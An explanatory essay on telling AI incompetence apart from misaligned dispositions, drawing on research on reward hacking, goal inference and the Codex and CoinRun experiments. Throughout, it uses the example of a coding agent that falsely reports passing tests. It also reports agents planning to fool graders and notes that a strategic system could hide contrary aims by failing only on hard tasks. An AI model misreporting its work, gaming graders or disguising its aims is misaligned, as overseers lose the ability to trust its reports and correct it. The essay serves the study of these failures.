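# Why incompetence becomes a less credible excuse for failures as AI capability grows

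## Two explanations of an AI failure and the argument that connects them

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does something its users did not want, there are two broad ways to explain it. In an inability explanation, the system lacked the skill, information or understanding to do better. In a goal-based explanation, it failed because of what it was disposed to pursue, whether a stable goal or just a tendency learned in training. Engineers have mostly assumed inability, and for weak systems they were mostly right. That assumption is harder to defend when the same system does comparable work well every day, and researchers now disagree about how much a system's competence should weigh against an inability explanation when it fails.

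Most of the systems in dispute are language models, programs that learn to continue text by processing enormous amounts of it. Developers then train them further to follow instructions. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers so that outputs that score well on some measure become more likely. A capability is something a system can do under favourable conditions, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. A goal, in this literature, is a result that a system's behaviour keeps tending towards as circumstances change; the term does not imply feelings or awareness. An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can run commands and edit files over many steps.

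Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in an invoicing program, run the program's tests and report back. The agent edits the code and runs the tests, and one of them fails. The agent then tells the developer that every test passed.

An agent may falsely report success because it misread the output, or because the tool cut off the line that recorded the failure. In that case, better tools or a better model should make such reports rarer. Alternatively, training may have given high scores to messages announcing success, so the agent now tends to produce them whether or not the work succeeded. A stronger model with that tendency would still write the false report, and would probably make it more convincing.

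The agent failed to fix the rounding error and also failed to report the failed test. It may have lacked the skill to fix the error, but it almost certainly could have reported the test result, since that takes one sentence and the information was in the output. A system can fail at the work for lack of skill and then misreport it for some other reason. An investigator who treats the two as a single failure will tend to blame both on lack of skill.

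### Trying and succeeding

Paul Christiano, a researcher who once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, gave the distinction its standard form in 2018. He proposed calling an AI system aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he called this property by the more specific name "intent alignment".

This definition of alignment concerns only motive. Christiano compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant can be aligned and still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or buy apples in the belief that the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. Teaching the assistant about the employer's taste in fruit would produce a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. The problem of building a useful system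 thus splits into motivation (whether it tries to do what the user wants) and competence (whether it succeeds). Inability explanations attribute a failure to a lack of competence, while goal-based explanations attribute it to motivation.

Christiano conceded that the definition is imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for software, and a system does not necessarily aim at the measure its developers trained it on. Evolution selected human beings for reproductive success, but few of them set out to maximise it. He also thought that asking whether a system is aligned with its user may mean nothing at very low levels of ability, such as when the system cannot even recognise that user. The definition is also hard to apply to a system that badly misunderstands its user's wishes, because it can behave exactly like one that pursues something else.

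Many people in machine learning use the word "alignment" more loosely. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, sort the rival meanings. One of them, which they call Task Reliability, counts a system as misaligned whenever its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs possible. By that definition, the coding agent is misaligned whichever explanation is true. In the narrower sense, misalignment is a mismatch between what a system is disposed to pursue and what its developers or users intend, so whether the agent is misaligned depends on what caused the failure. The difference matters in practice, because Jha and colleagues show that harms from incompetence and harms from misdirected competence can call for different responses. Training a model to make fewer things up reduces the harms of incompetence, but someone who fears capable systems with bad aims may object to that training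 because it makes the system more competent without changing its aims.

### What the system knew

Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most mental work) distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew. In that plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call a failure misalignment when the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know that its outputs would lead to such harm. For example, an agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line and burns it out without knowing that the line needed maintenance. A system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong, but that stand up to human scrutiny, is misaligned.

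Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to deal with most AI mistakes, as it does with human ones. But they want closer oversight during training to prevent misalignment, and monitoring and access controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider in case that oversight fails.

Shah and colleagues deliberately use "know" in a broad sense. They ask whether the harm arose for an intrinsic or an extrinsic reason. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict and that must therefore lie in the system or its training. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings the system could not see. In their example, a system tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it. The reason is extrinsic, so the failure is a mistake. A bias that a model cannot put into words still counts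 as intrinsic if researchers could detect it with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Flawed training data and flawed rewards also count as intrinsic. By this standard, an agent whose training rewarded announcements of success "knows" the reason for its false report, even if it never writes that reason down.

### What the boat could not know

A well-known failure of an earlier generation of AI shows how much the meaning of "know" matters. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by trial and error, with the game's score as its reward. Human players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course, but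 the researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

That program was good at scoring points, but it had no way of knowing that its designers wanted something else. It couldn't understand language, so nobody could have told it, and the score was the only sign of their wishes it received. OpenAI therefore blamed the reward, and most of the remedies it suggested would supply the missing information. The program could imitate human players, people could rate its play, or it could train on many games and infer a "common sense" idea of what a race is for.

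Both explanations fit the boat, though people often write as if only one could be true. The program lacked the understanding to do better, and it was also disposed to pursue points. It would seem to count as misaligned under Shah and colleagues' criterion, since a flawed reward is an intrinsic reason. People found the episode funny because the program knew nothing, in the everyday sense of the word.

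Ignorance of a task's purpose doesn't explain such failures in a current language model. Its training text includes many descriptions of races, exams, contracts and jobs, and when asked, it can explain that the aim of a boat race is to finish first and that a test suite checks whether code works. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces the change through cases of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the setup instead of doing the intended task. Simple early programs found their exploits more or less by accident, and training reinforced whatever had scored well. Agents in 2026 write out plans for fooling the grader. The independent evaluator METR and others have found that some of them break an instruction not to cheat while referring to that instruction in their reasoning.

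Ignorance was the default explanation for the boat's behavior, and anyone who alleged more would have needed evidence. When an agent reports a failed test as passed, the claim that it did not know this was wrong now needs evidence too.

### The argument in steps

The inference from a failure to a system's dispositions runs like this:

1. **Ability.** The system was able to act rightly in that situation.
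2. **Knowledge.** It knew, in that situation, what acting rightly was.
3. **No accident.** Nothing else broke down between the knowledge and the action.
4. **Conclusion.** So the system's dispositions explain the failure.

This argument works by elimination, so it depends on having listed all the alternatives. It also depends on using "know" in the ordinary sense, meaning that information about the right action was available to the system when it acted. In Shah and colleagues' wider sense, the step about knowledge would already assume the conclusion, because a harmful tendency left by bad training would count as knowledge of that tendency.

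Researchers already use parts of the argument as a test. OpenAI's 2021 paper on its code-writing model Codex included the ability and knowledge conditions in its definition of misalignment. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to judge about 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions. Among other things, the judge looked for "overselling", where an agent leads the user to think the work is more complete or better checked than it is. It was told to consider whether an accurate report was easy to give, and to exclude cases where accuracy "would have required capabilities or knowledge the assistant plainly lacked". With those cases excluded, Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset and in 0.1 per cent of 3,627 sessions from its own staff's use. The judge did not have to show that the agent misled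 anyone on purpose, so a flagged session is better evidence that the agent had the ability and knowledge to report accurately than that the overselling was not an accident.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a disposition can be as shallow as a habit of ending on good news, and the four steps don't imply a plan, let alone malice. Doubts about the premises also add up, so someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of the three may be as little as 70 per cent sure that all three are true.

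The argument is usually accompanied by a further claim that needs separate support, which is that growing capability makes the ability and knowledge steps true more often. Shah and colleagues write that mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so making systems more capable is a large part of reducing them. This is close to a truism for ability, but it holds only partly for knowledge, because a more capable system can still lack facts that nobody gave it. Shah and colleagues mention hospitals, where staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, so an AI system with access only to the digital records may decide badly however capable it is. The claim also doesn't cover accidents, since a system can become much more skilled and still lose track of something before it acts.

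### Where the objections land

Some critics dispute the ability step. People give their hardest work to the best systems, so the failures they see come disproportionately from tasks at the edge of what those systems can do. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* acknowledges that its examples often come from very difficult or hard-to-check tasks, and that this probably makes the misbehaviour it describes both more common and more visible. As its title indicates, it does not treat this as a full excuse. The objection weakens inferences from botched work much more than it weakens inferences from false reports about that work.

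A different objection to the knowledge step is that a model may condemn an action when asked about it but not have that judgement available while acting. In Kunvar Thaman's benchmark of reward hacking, which Rogero cites, the model's written reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of the episodes. Thaman took this as a sign that models often frame their exploits as legitimate problem-solving. The written reasoning alone does not show whether this framing reflects sincere confusion about what the task allowed, which would be a failure of knowledge, or rationalisation.

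Others accept that the system was capable and had the information it needed, but argue that something may have gone wrong between reading that information and reporting it. The invoicing agent may have read the failing line early in a long session and then, hundreds of steps later, written its summary from an incomplete record. People often make this mistake, and nobody infers that they were pursuing a goal by making it. Evidence of the system's capability does less to answer this objection than the others, because this one already accepts the first two steps of the argument.

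The trouble with "trying" also affects the last step. All behaviour reflects some disposition, even if only a disposition to slip, so the conclusion risks being true of everything. It becomes testable if the disposition is towards some result, because an investigator can then look for its effects. A missing skill stays missing whether or not anyone will check the work, but a tendency to pursue the appearance of success should show up more when checks are weak and less when an honest report of failure carries no penalty.

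The evidence so far does not show that more capable models simply misbehave more, and Rogero calls the results mixed. Cursor, which makes coding tools, found that more capable models generally do more reward hacking, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. On the SpecBench benchmark, however, more capable models did less of it overall. The four steps are about the cause of a given failure rather than the number of failures, so neither result counts against them.

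## How rising ability changes what a failure is evidence of

A failure is evidence for one explanation over another to the extent that it was more likely under that explanation. We can calculate how much it should change the probability of each explanation with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

Let q be the chance that a system has a contrary disposition in the situation at hand, meaning a tendency to pursue something other than what its user wants. This is the prior, the estimate an observer would give before seeing the outcome. Let m be the chance that a system with that disposition fails at the task, and let a be the success rate of a well-disposed system on the same task. A system can fail with a contrary disposition, which happens with probability qm, or without one, which happens with probability (1 − q)(1 − a). Given a failure, the probability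 of the goal-based explanation is therefore

qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − a))

Suppose that q is 1 per cent and m is 0.5, so a contrary disposition is rare and spoils the task half the time. A million attempts would then turn out like this:

| Success rate of a well-disposed system (a) | Failures with a contrary disposition | Failures without one | Share with a contrary disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5,000 | 396,000 | about 1% |
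| 0.99 | 5,000 | 9,900 | about 34% |
| 0.999 | 5,000 | 990 | about 83% |

The contrary disposition is equally common in the top and bottom rows and causes the same trouble in both. Its share of the failures grows because the ordinary failures have nearly disappeared. Someone who reads only incident reports could easily mistake this growing share for a rise in misalignment, even though the failures users suffer have fallen from 401,000 to about 6,000.

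The result also depends heavily on q. If q is 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the goal-based explanation has a probability of only about 5 per cent, even at a success rate of 0.999. The failure is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of a contrary disposition by m / (1 − a), which here is 500, but those odds started at about 10,000 to one against. So two people can agree about how capable a system is and still disagree about why it failed, because they began with different priors.

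The invoicing agent described earlier shows that how much a failure reveals about an agent's disposition depends on the task as much as the system. If well-disposed agents fix that sort of rounding error 60 per cent of the time, the agent's failure to fix it is almost no evidence about its disposition. Its false report of the failed test is strong evidence if well-disposed agents report such failures correctly 999 times in a thousand.

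The formula gives only the probability that the system had a contrary disposition, and a system with such a disposition can also fail because it lacks skill. Lack of skill might still account for most of that system's failures at a success rate of 0.60, but it would account for hardly any at 0.999.

Small children seem to reason in much the same way. *Not So Innocent*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports experiments in which children watched two agents refuse to help. The children still preferred the more competent agent, but inferred that the less competent one was nicer. Refusing to help when helping is easy suggests a lack of motivation, but the less competent agent has the excuse that helping is hard for it.

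### Adding lapses

In the calculation so far, a well-disposed system fails only as often as its measured success rate implies. If that rate comes from short, tidy tests, it will not reflect many performance failures, in which a system has an ability but does not use it because of limits such as memory, attention or the form of the task.

Suppose that a well-disposed system able to do the task lapses in this way 1 per cent of the time. With q at 1 per cent, m at 0.5 and a at 0.999, the million attempts now produce about 9,900 lapses in addition to the 5,000 failures with a contrary disposition and the 990 from inability. The probability of the goal-based explanation drops from 83 per cent to about 31 per cent, and a lapse becomes the most likely explanation, at 62 per cent.

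Further gains in skill would barely change this. Even if a well-disposed system never failed for lack of ability, carelessness would still be a credible excuse. While the lapse rate stayed at 1 per cent, the probability of the goal-based explanation could not rise above about 34 per cent.

### Reading goals from choices

Researchers have a more general model of how behaviour reveals goals, usually called noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality. They developed it mainly so that machines could learn what people want. The model assumes that an agent usually picks the option that serves its goal best but sometimes errs, and that it makes serious errors less often than minor ones. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives each option a probability proportional to e raised to the power β × r, where r measures how well the option serves the agent's goal and β measures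 how reliably the agent acts on that goal. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option.

In a simple example, an agent can either report a failed test or announce success. The honest report is worth one unit more than the announcement if the agent wants to inform the user, and one unit less if it wants to appear successful. An observer starts with a 1 per cent probability that the agent wants to appear successful, then sees it falsely announce success. At β = 0, the probability stays at 1 per cent because the agent chooses at random whatever its goal. At β = 1, the agent picks the option that suits its goal 73 per cent of the time, and the probability rises to nearly 3 per cent. At β = 5, it does so 99.3 per cent of the time, and the probability rises to 60 per cent. These results follow from the earlier formula, with m and a both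 depending on β.

Jeon and colleagues show that in the limit, where an agent always chooses the best available option for its goal, an observer can rule out every goal that another available option would have served better.

Assuming that limit too soon is dangerous. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that an observer who assumes a higher β becomes more confident about the agent's goal, whether or not that confidence is justified. If the agent made a mistake, the likelihood of its true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Assuming too low a β does less harm. If the agent chooses perfectly, its true goal still fits the evidence at least as well as any other, but the observer is less sure of it than they could be.

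Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring toward a low β, and measuring it on tasks where the observer already knows the goal. In their simulations, a β fitted to five pieces of feedback on each of four known goals did almost as well as the true value. They also argue for a separate β for each kind of feedback, because some kinds are harder to give well. An investigator of AI failures has the same reason not to assume that an AI's success rate on coding puzzles also applies to its progress reports.

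Better choices do not always reveal more about an agent's goals, however. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver who may or may not care about going fast. A driver who plans well behaves the same either way, so their driving reveals nothing about the preference. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed reveals it by starting to overtake on the wrong side. In the paper's simulations, nearly every type of irrationality tested could make goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did, if the observer had the right model of the errors. An observer with the wrong model could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept their prior.

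If doing honest work and appearing to do it usually require the same actions, a capable system's long run of successes shows that it is competent but not which of the two it is aiming for. A failure on an easy task is more informative because the two aims may have required different actions on that task.

The meaning of "noise" is also ambiguous. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists reach the same formula by assuming that people always make their best choice but act partly on things the observer cannot see. On that reading, some apparent errors are not errors. For example, an agent that seems to ignore an instruction may have been following another one that the investigator has not found.

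Random noise is a poor model of many real mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that it cannot cover all the ways people fall short of acting optimally. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) says the model is still standard in training systems on human preferences, but objects that it treats departures from the best choice as random when many are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work. But an observer who allows only for random noise cannot distinguish this from the possibility that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

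### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is much worse than it looks. They split an agent into a goal and a "planner", which is whatever turns the goal into actions and contains all of the agent's skill and bias, and asked whether an observer could recover the two parts from the agent's behaviour.

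Without further assumptions, an observer cannot infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner leads from that goal to that behaviour. One such planner ignores the goal and always produces that behaviour. More observation does not help, because this holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

So the invoicing agent may want to report honestly but be bad at it, want to look successful and be good at it, or want to look like a failure but be so bad at it that it reports success every time. The last explanation is implausible, but it predicts the agent's actions exactly as well as the other two.

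Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and goal together, and found that some absurd explanations were among the simplest. In one, the agent has no goal and its planner simply produces the observed behaviour. In another, the agent's only goal is to do exactly what it does. Reversing both the goal and the planner of any explanation also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite and always gets it wrong.

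A sensible account of a person is probably longer than these because it has to include the size of each bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but don't prove it, and their formal results assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a goal are short.

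The Bayesian formula has the same gap. Its denominator is the overall failure rate, which anyone can measure. Nearly 6,000 failures in a million attempts could come from a highly skilled system with a 1 per cent chance of a contrary disposition, as in the table's bottom row, or from a perfectly well-disposed system that succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time. The number a is the success rate of a *well-disposed* system, so measuring it on a real system requires an assumption about that system's disposition.

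Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share many of these beliefs, or they could not agree so often about each other's motives. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested some possible assumptions on simulated agents, some of them short-sighted or overconfident, that moved around a grid towards rewarding squares. The researchers assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. That assumption is not enough by itself, because an agent that perfectly pursues a goal looks the same as one that perfectly avoids its opposite.

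Shah and colleagues therefore added the assumption that the agent is close to optimal, by starting their learning program from an optimal planner and letting it adjust. When the goals this program inferred were pursued, they yielded an average of 86.4 per cent of the maximum possible reward, compared with 2.6 per cent without the optimal starting point. A different version, which knew the agents' goals on some tasks and used them to learn how the agents planned, reached 89.5 per cent. These were small artificial worlds, and the researchers found that the inaccuracy of their learned planners cancelled out much of the benefit, but the gap between 86.4 and 2.6 shows how heavily the program relied on the assumption of competence to infer goals.

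People also rely on that assumption when they say that a capable system must have known better. A strong record makes it more reasonable to treat a system's actions as a good guide to what it pursues, but only with some assumption about its goals, because "close to optimal" always means close to optimal for some goal.

Economists use similar methods. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players wanted to win, which let them infer what the players believed about the chances of each serve. They also cite a proof that an observer can recover a noisily rational agent's goals, up to a constant, by watching it in two sufficiently different environments. Developers can change an AI system's environment relatively easily, since they can run the same task with and without a grader. But if the observer knows nothing about how the agent plans, Armstrong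 and Mindermann's result still applies, however many environments there are.

An observer can also look inside the agent. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and decides to stay in the hand. She may want Bob's money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his cards are better. She acts the same way in either case, but someone who could read her algorithm could tell the two apart. This works only if the observer can tell what the internal steps represent, because a variable named "chance of winning" may track something else.

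### Hanlon's razor as a claim about priors

People often use Hanlon's razor to decide whether a failure reflects malice or incompetence: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." In *Hanlon's Razor*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne and the psychologist Peter Ditto (2021) examine whether this is good advice and read it as a presumption that evidence can overturn. On their reading, when either a moral defect or an epistemic one could plausibly explain an error, the observer should prefer the epistemic explanation as long as it is adequate. They take "stupidity" to include missing information and lapses of attention, and "malice" to include self-interest.

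When the razor is applied to an AI system, a contrary disposition takes the place of malice, and the razor becomes a claim about the numbers in Bayes' rule. It gives the right answer when failures by systems without a contrary disposition outnumber failures by systems with one. Ignoring lapses, and with q at 1 per cent and m at 0.5, that holds until a well-disposed system succeeds about 99.5 per cent of the time. With q at 0.01 per cent, it holds until about 99.995 per cent. Lapses raise this threshold, and if they are common enough, the razor keeps giving the right answer however capable the system becomes. The point at which the razor stops being useful therefore varies, and improving systems reach it on easy tasks long before they reach it on hard ones.

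Ballantyne and Ditto doubt the razor's premise that error is more common than malice in human conflicts generally. But they give another reason for using the razor. People tend to assume the worst about their opponents' motives, and a rule that leans the other way may correct for this. Their evidence is about how people judge other people, though, and engineers who have spent years fixing ordinary bugs may already lean towards explaining an AI's failures by inability.

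People with bad motives can also exploit the razor by seeming confused, if they know that others will give them the benefit of the doubt. Ballantyne and Ditto put the cynical version as "Never admit to malice when stupidity will suffice." Most contrary dispositions in AI systems need not involve this strategy, and a habit of announcing success would show up on easy and hard tasks alike. But a system deliberately working against its users would do best to fail on tasks where a is low, because well-disposed systems also fail there and each failure is weak evidence. The inference from ability is therefore better at detecting crude dispositions than strategic ones.

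### Whether the prior changes too

In the table, q stayed fixed while a increased. In reality both may change with capability, and researchers have reasons to expect either a rise or a fall in q.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three mechanisms. Only the first, that more capable systems may be more likely to be misaligned, raises q. Such systems may do more of their reasoning internally, where developers cannot read it, so a system could come to deceive its developers strategically without anyone detecting this or training it away. Redwood Research also expects future abilities to come increasingly from training on long tasks, which it thinks makes misalignment more likely. The other two mechanisms are that people will give capable systems more work, more freedom and less supervision, and that these systems will be better at causing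 harm if they try. Both increase the damage a contrary disposition could do, but not the probability that a given failure came from one.

Redwood Research guesses that AI systems able to speed up AI research threefold would, without specific precautions, pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of AI taking control from humans. Its guess for systems that could fully automate the research is 25 per cent. That hundredfold increase combines all three mechanisms, so it cannot be used to estimate how q grows. Redwood Research expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high.

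On the other hand, a more capable model may understand more accurately what its developers meant, so that training on imperfect examples leaves fewer wrong tendencies behind. Better models can also help developers find the scoring flaws that teach those tendencies. And some contrary dispositions matter only when the work has gone badly. An agent that fixes the rounding error has no failed test to hide, so an agent with a habit of false reporting would make fewer false reports as its skill grew. But having fewer failures to hide would not reduce q for the occasions when the fix fails and the agent has to say so.

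The mixed results on reward hacking that Rogero collected do not settle which effect is stronger. Greater ability makes a failure more suspicious only if it reduces ordinary failures faster than goal-based ones, whose rate depends on q and m. If a rises from 0.99 to 0.999 while q falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, both kinds of failure become about ten times rarer, and the probability of the goal-based explanation stays at about a third. If q instead doubles to 2 per cent, that probability rises to 91 per cent.

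## Showing that a system could have done the task

The calculations so far took the success rate of a well-disposed system as given. In practice, someone has to measure that rate, often on a system whose disposition is in dispute. OpenAI's 2021 paper on its code-writing model Codex included an early attempt to define what counts as proof of ability. The researchers were looking for problems that would persist as models improved, so they needed to distinguish a model that cannot write good code from one that can but does not.

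"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" counts a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even a latent one, and gives two kinds of sufficient evidence. The first is that someone can get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, training it on far less data than it originally learned from, altering its internal workings, or using some other technique that draws on abilities the model already has. Researchers now call this elicitation. The second is that the model can do a larger task that requires the one in question, as long multiplication requires addition. This second kind is a weaker guide to what a model can output, because a model may use a skill internally and still be unable to show it when asked.

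Under the paper's definition, a model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, can output A, and can tell situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. An accidental failure can meet these conditions, so the invoicing agent would count as misaligned even if it had merely lost track of the failed test. The last condition is also easy to meet, because it requires only that someone could get the model to make the distinction, not that the model made it at the time. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledged "various problems and subtleties".

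Their experiment used 158 short programming problems. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as a count off by one. Programs with these bugs usually ran but gave wrong answers. The researchers then asked Codex to solve each problem after showing it three solutions to other problems, either all correct or all buggy. In some runs they also told it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and this gap was wider in larger models. The instruction helped only a little.

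The evidence of ability is good, since the same models solved more of the same problems when the examples were correct. The evidence that Codex could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because the researchers only assumed that they could easily train it to detect the instruction. They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples confused Codex by being unfamiliar, because it had learned from public code that contains many such mistakes. The widening gap is harder to interpret than it looks, since a small model that solves few problems even after good examples has little room to do worse.

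### Whether continuing text is a goal

Codex may just have been continuing the text in the same style. A model trained to predict what comes next in a file will tend to follow buggy code with more buggy code, because real files usually continue the way they started. The researchers preferred this explanation, and thought Codex was better described as "trying" to continue its prompt than as trying to help.

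Matching the quality of the preceding code still counts as a goal in a thin sense. If we attribute that goal to a model, we can predict that it will write good code after good code and buggy code after buggy code, and that it won't respond much to an instruction. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar standard, under which a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view the behaviour as doing some task well, whether or not the model represents that goal internally or desires to pursue it.

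The experiment supports a mild goal-based explanation. Nothing in it suggests that Codex favoured bugs as such, and a user with cleaner code would have got cleaner code back. Codex may also not have known what the user wanted. Three buggy solutions are some evidence that the user wants another, since a teacher collecting examples of common mistakes might write the same prompt. The runs with the explicit instruction are stronger evidence because they removed most of that doubt and the gap remained.

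### Three senses of "able"

When researchers say that a model can do a task, they may mean that it succeeds at least once in many attempts, succeeds reliably, or would succeed after further training. One version of Codex solved 32.2 per cent of its test problems with one attempt at each, but 59.5 per cent when one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. Another version tried eight times to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, and got it right three times. Most of the wrong answers treated 1 as prime, although an example in the prompt showed that it is not.

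*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's chance of success. On some tasks a correct answer is practically impossible, and on others the model succeeds reliably. On tasks in between, results vary a lot between attempts, and a correct answer may be a lucky guess.

A lucky success does little to make a later failure suspicious. Suppose a coding agent has fixed a certain type of bug once in 100 attempts, and that 1 per cent is its true success rate when well disposed. Suppose also that it has a 1 per cent chance of having a contrary disposition, which would make it fail every time. A well-disposed agent fails 99 per cent of the time, so one more failure raises the probability of a contrary disposition from 1 per cent to only 1.01 per cent. Even 100 further failures would raise it only to about 2.7 per cent, because a well-disposed agent would fail that many times in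 a row more than a third of the time. If a well-disposed agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time instead, a single failure would raise the probability to about 50 per cent.

High reliability takes a lot of testing to establish. If a system succeeds in 100 out of 100 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester would need to see about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

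The tests also have to resemble the case in dispute. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar tasks, and warns against treating one failed item as a diagnosis. A single failure may be due to an unlucky run, ambiguous wording, or grading software that misread the answer. For the invoicing agent's false report, the relevant tests measure whether the model reports accurately at the end of real coding sessions in which a software test failed.

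Success after further training is harder to interpret, because training can teach a skill as well as reveal one. Shah, Varma and colleagues adapted the Codex definition and count a model as capable of a task if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with how long it would take to learn the task from scratch. They call this definition provisional and set no cut-off for "quickly". Even so, the amount of training needed helps show whether the model already had the skill. If the invoicing agent starts reporting failed tests after five examples of honest reports, it must already have had the skill, since five examples could hardly teach a model to read test output and describe it in a sentence. If it needs ten thousand examples before it can fix rounding errors, it probably learned the skill from them.

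The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat a model before and after tuning as two different models, so success after tuning is only indirect evidence about the original. They suggest that we could measure how hard an ability is to elicit by how much computing power that takes.

### What the system was trying to do

Roughly, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has an ability if, under some set of background conditions, such as a particular style of prompt, its attempts would reliably succeed across a range of examples. A model counts as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the model is directed at that task. This does not require a will or an intention.

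The condition about trying excludes coincidences. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the answer will be right but no evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying is to alter the input. A model that is adding should change its answer when 23 becomes 24, and keep it when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that is only following the instruction will output 57 every time.

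An investigator could apply the same method to the invoicing agent by rerunning the end of its session with different test results. If the agent says that every test passed whether or not one failed, its message is probably not based on the results. The investigator would also have to check that the agent could see the changed result, because an agent that couldn't see it would also give the same message each time.

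To measure ability, Harding and Sharadin discard the outputs that were not attempts at the task and look at how reliably the rest succeed. The result is close to *a* in the earlier formula, the success rate of a well-disposed system. The investigator still has to assume which changes to the input matter for the task, so the method does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot separate skill from goals. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour does not fully settle whether a model was trying, and that researchers may have to examine its internal states to find out.

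Harding and Sharadin apply their account to training a model on human ratings of its answers. Such training makes a model much less likely to produce hate speech, but some prompts still elicit it. They conclude that the training mostly changes how often the model tries and leaves its chance of success when it does try about the same, which makes a refusal poor evidence of inability.

The account faces a problem when a system cannot try. Suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet many people would say it had lost the ability. Philosophers call this the Lehrer–Chisholm objection. Harding and Sharadin say they could amend their account to require some action that is practically available to the model and would lead to success if the model tried it. Kittle (2023) argues in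 *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that this amendment does not escape the objection.

The dispute matters for AI failures because a disposition could be so strong that an agent never attempts an honest report. If that counted as inability, any bad habit would be an excuse once it was rigid enough. When explaining a failure, it is more useful to say that such an agent has the skill to report honestly but lacks the disposition, since teaching it more about test output would not change what it reports.

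### Skill that carries over without the goal

Sometimes a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something its designers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In the best-known example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent by trial and error on a video game called CoinRun (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. The coin was always at the far right during training, but the researchers then put it in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that had lost its skill would have died or got stuck, and the researchers counted those outcomes separately, as failures of capability.

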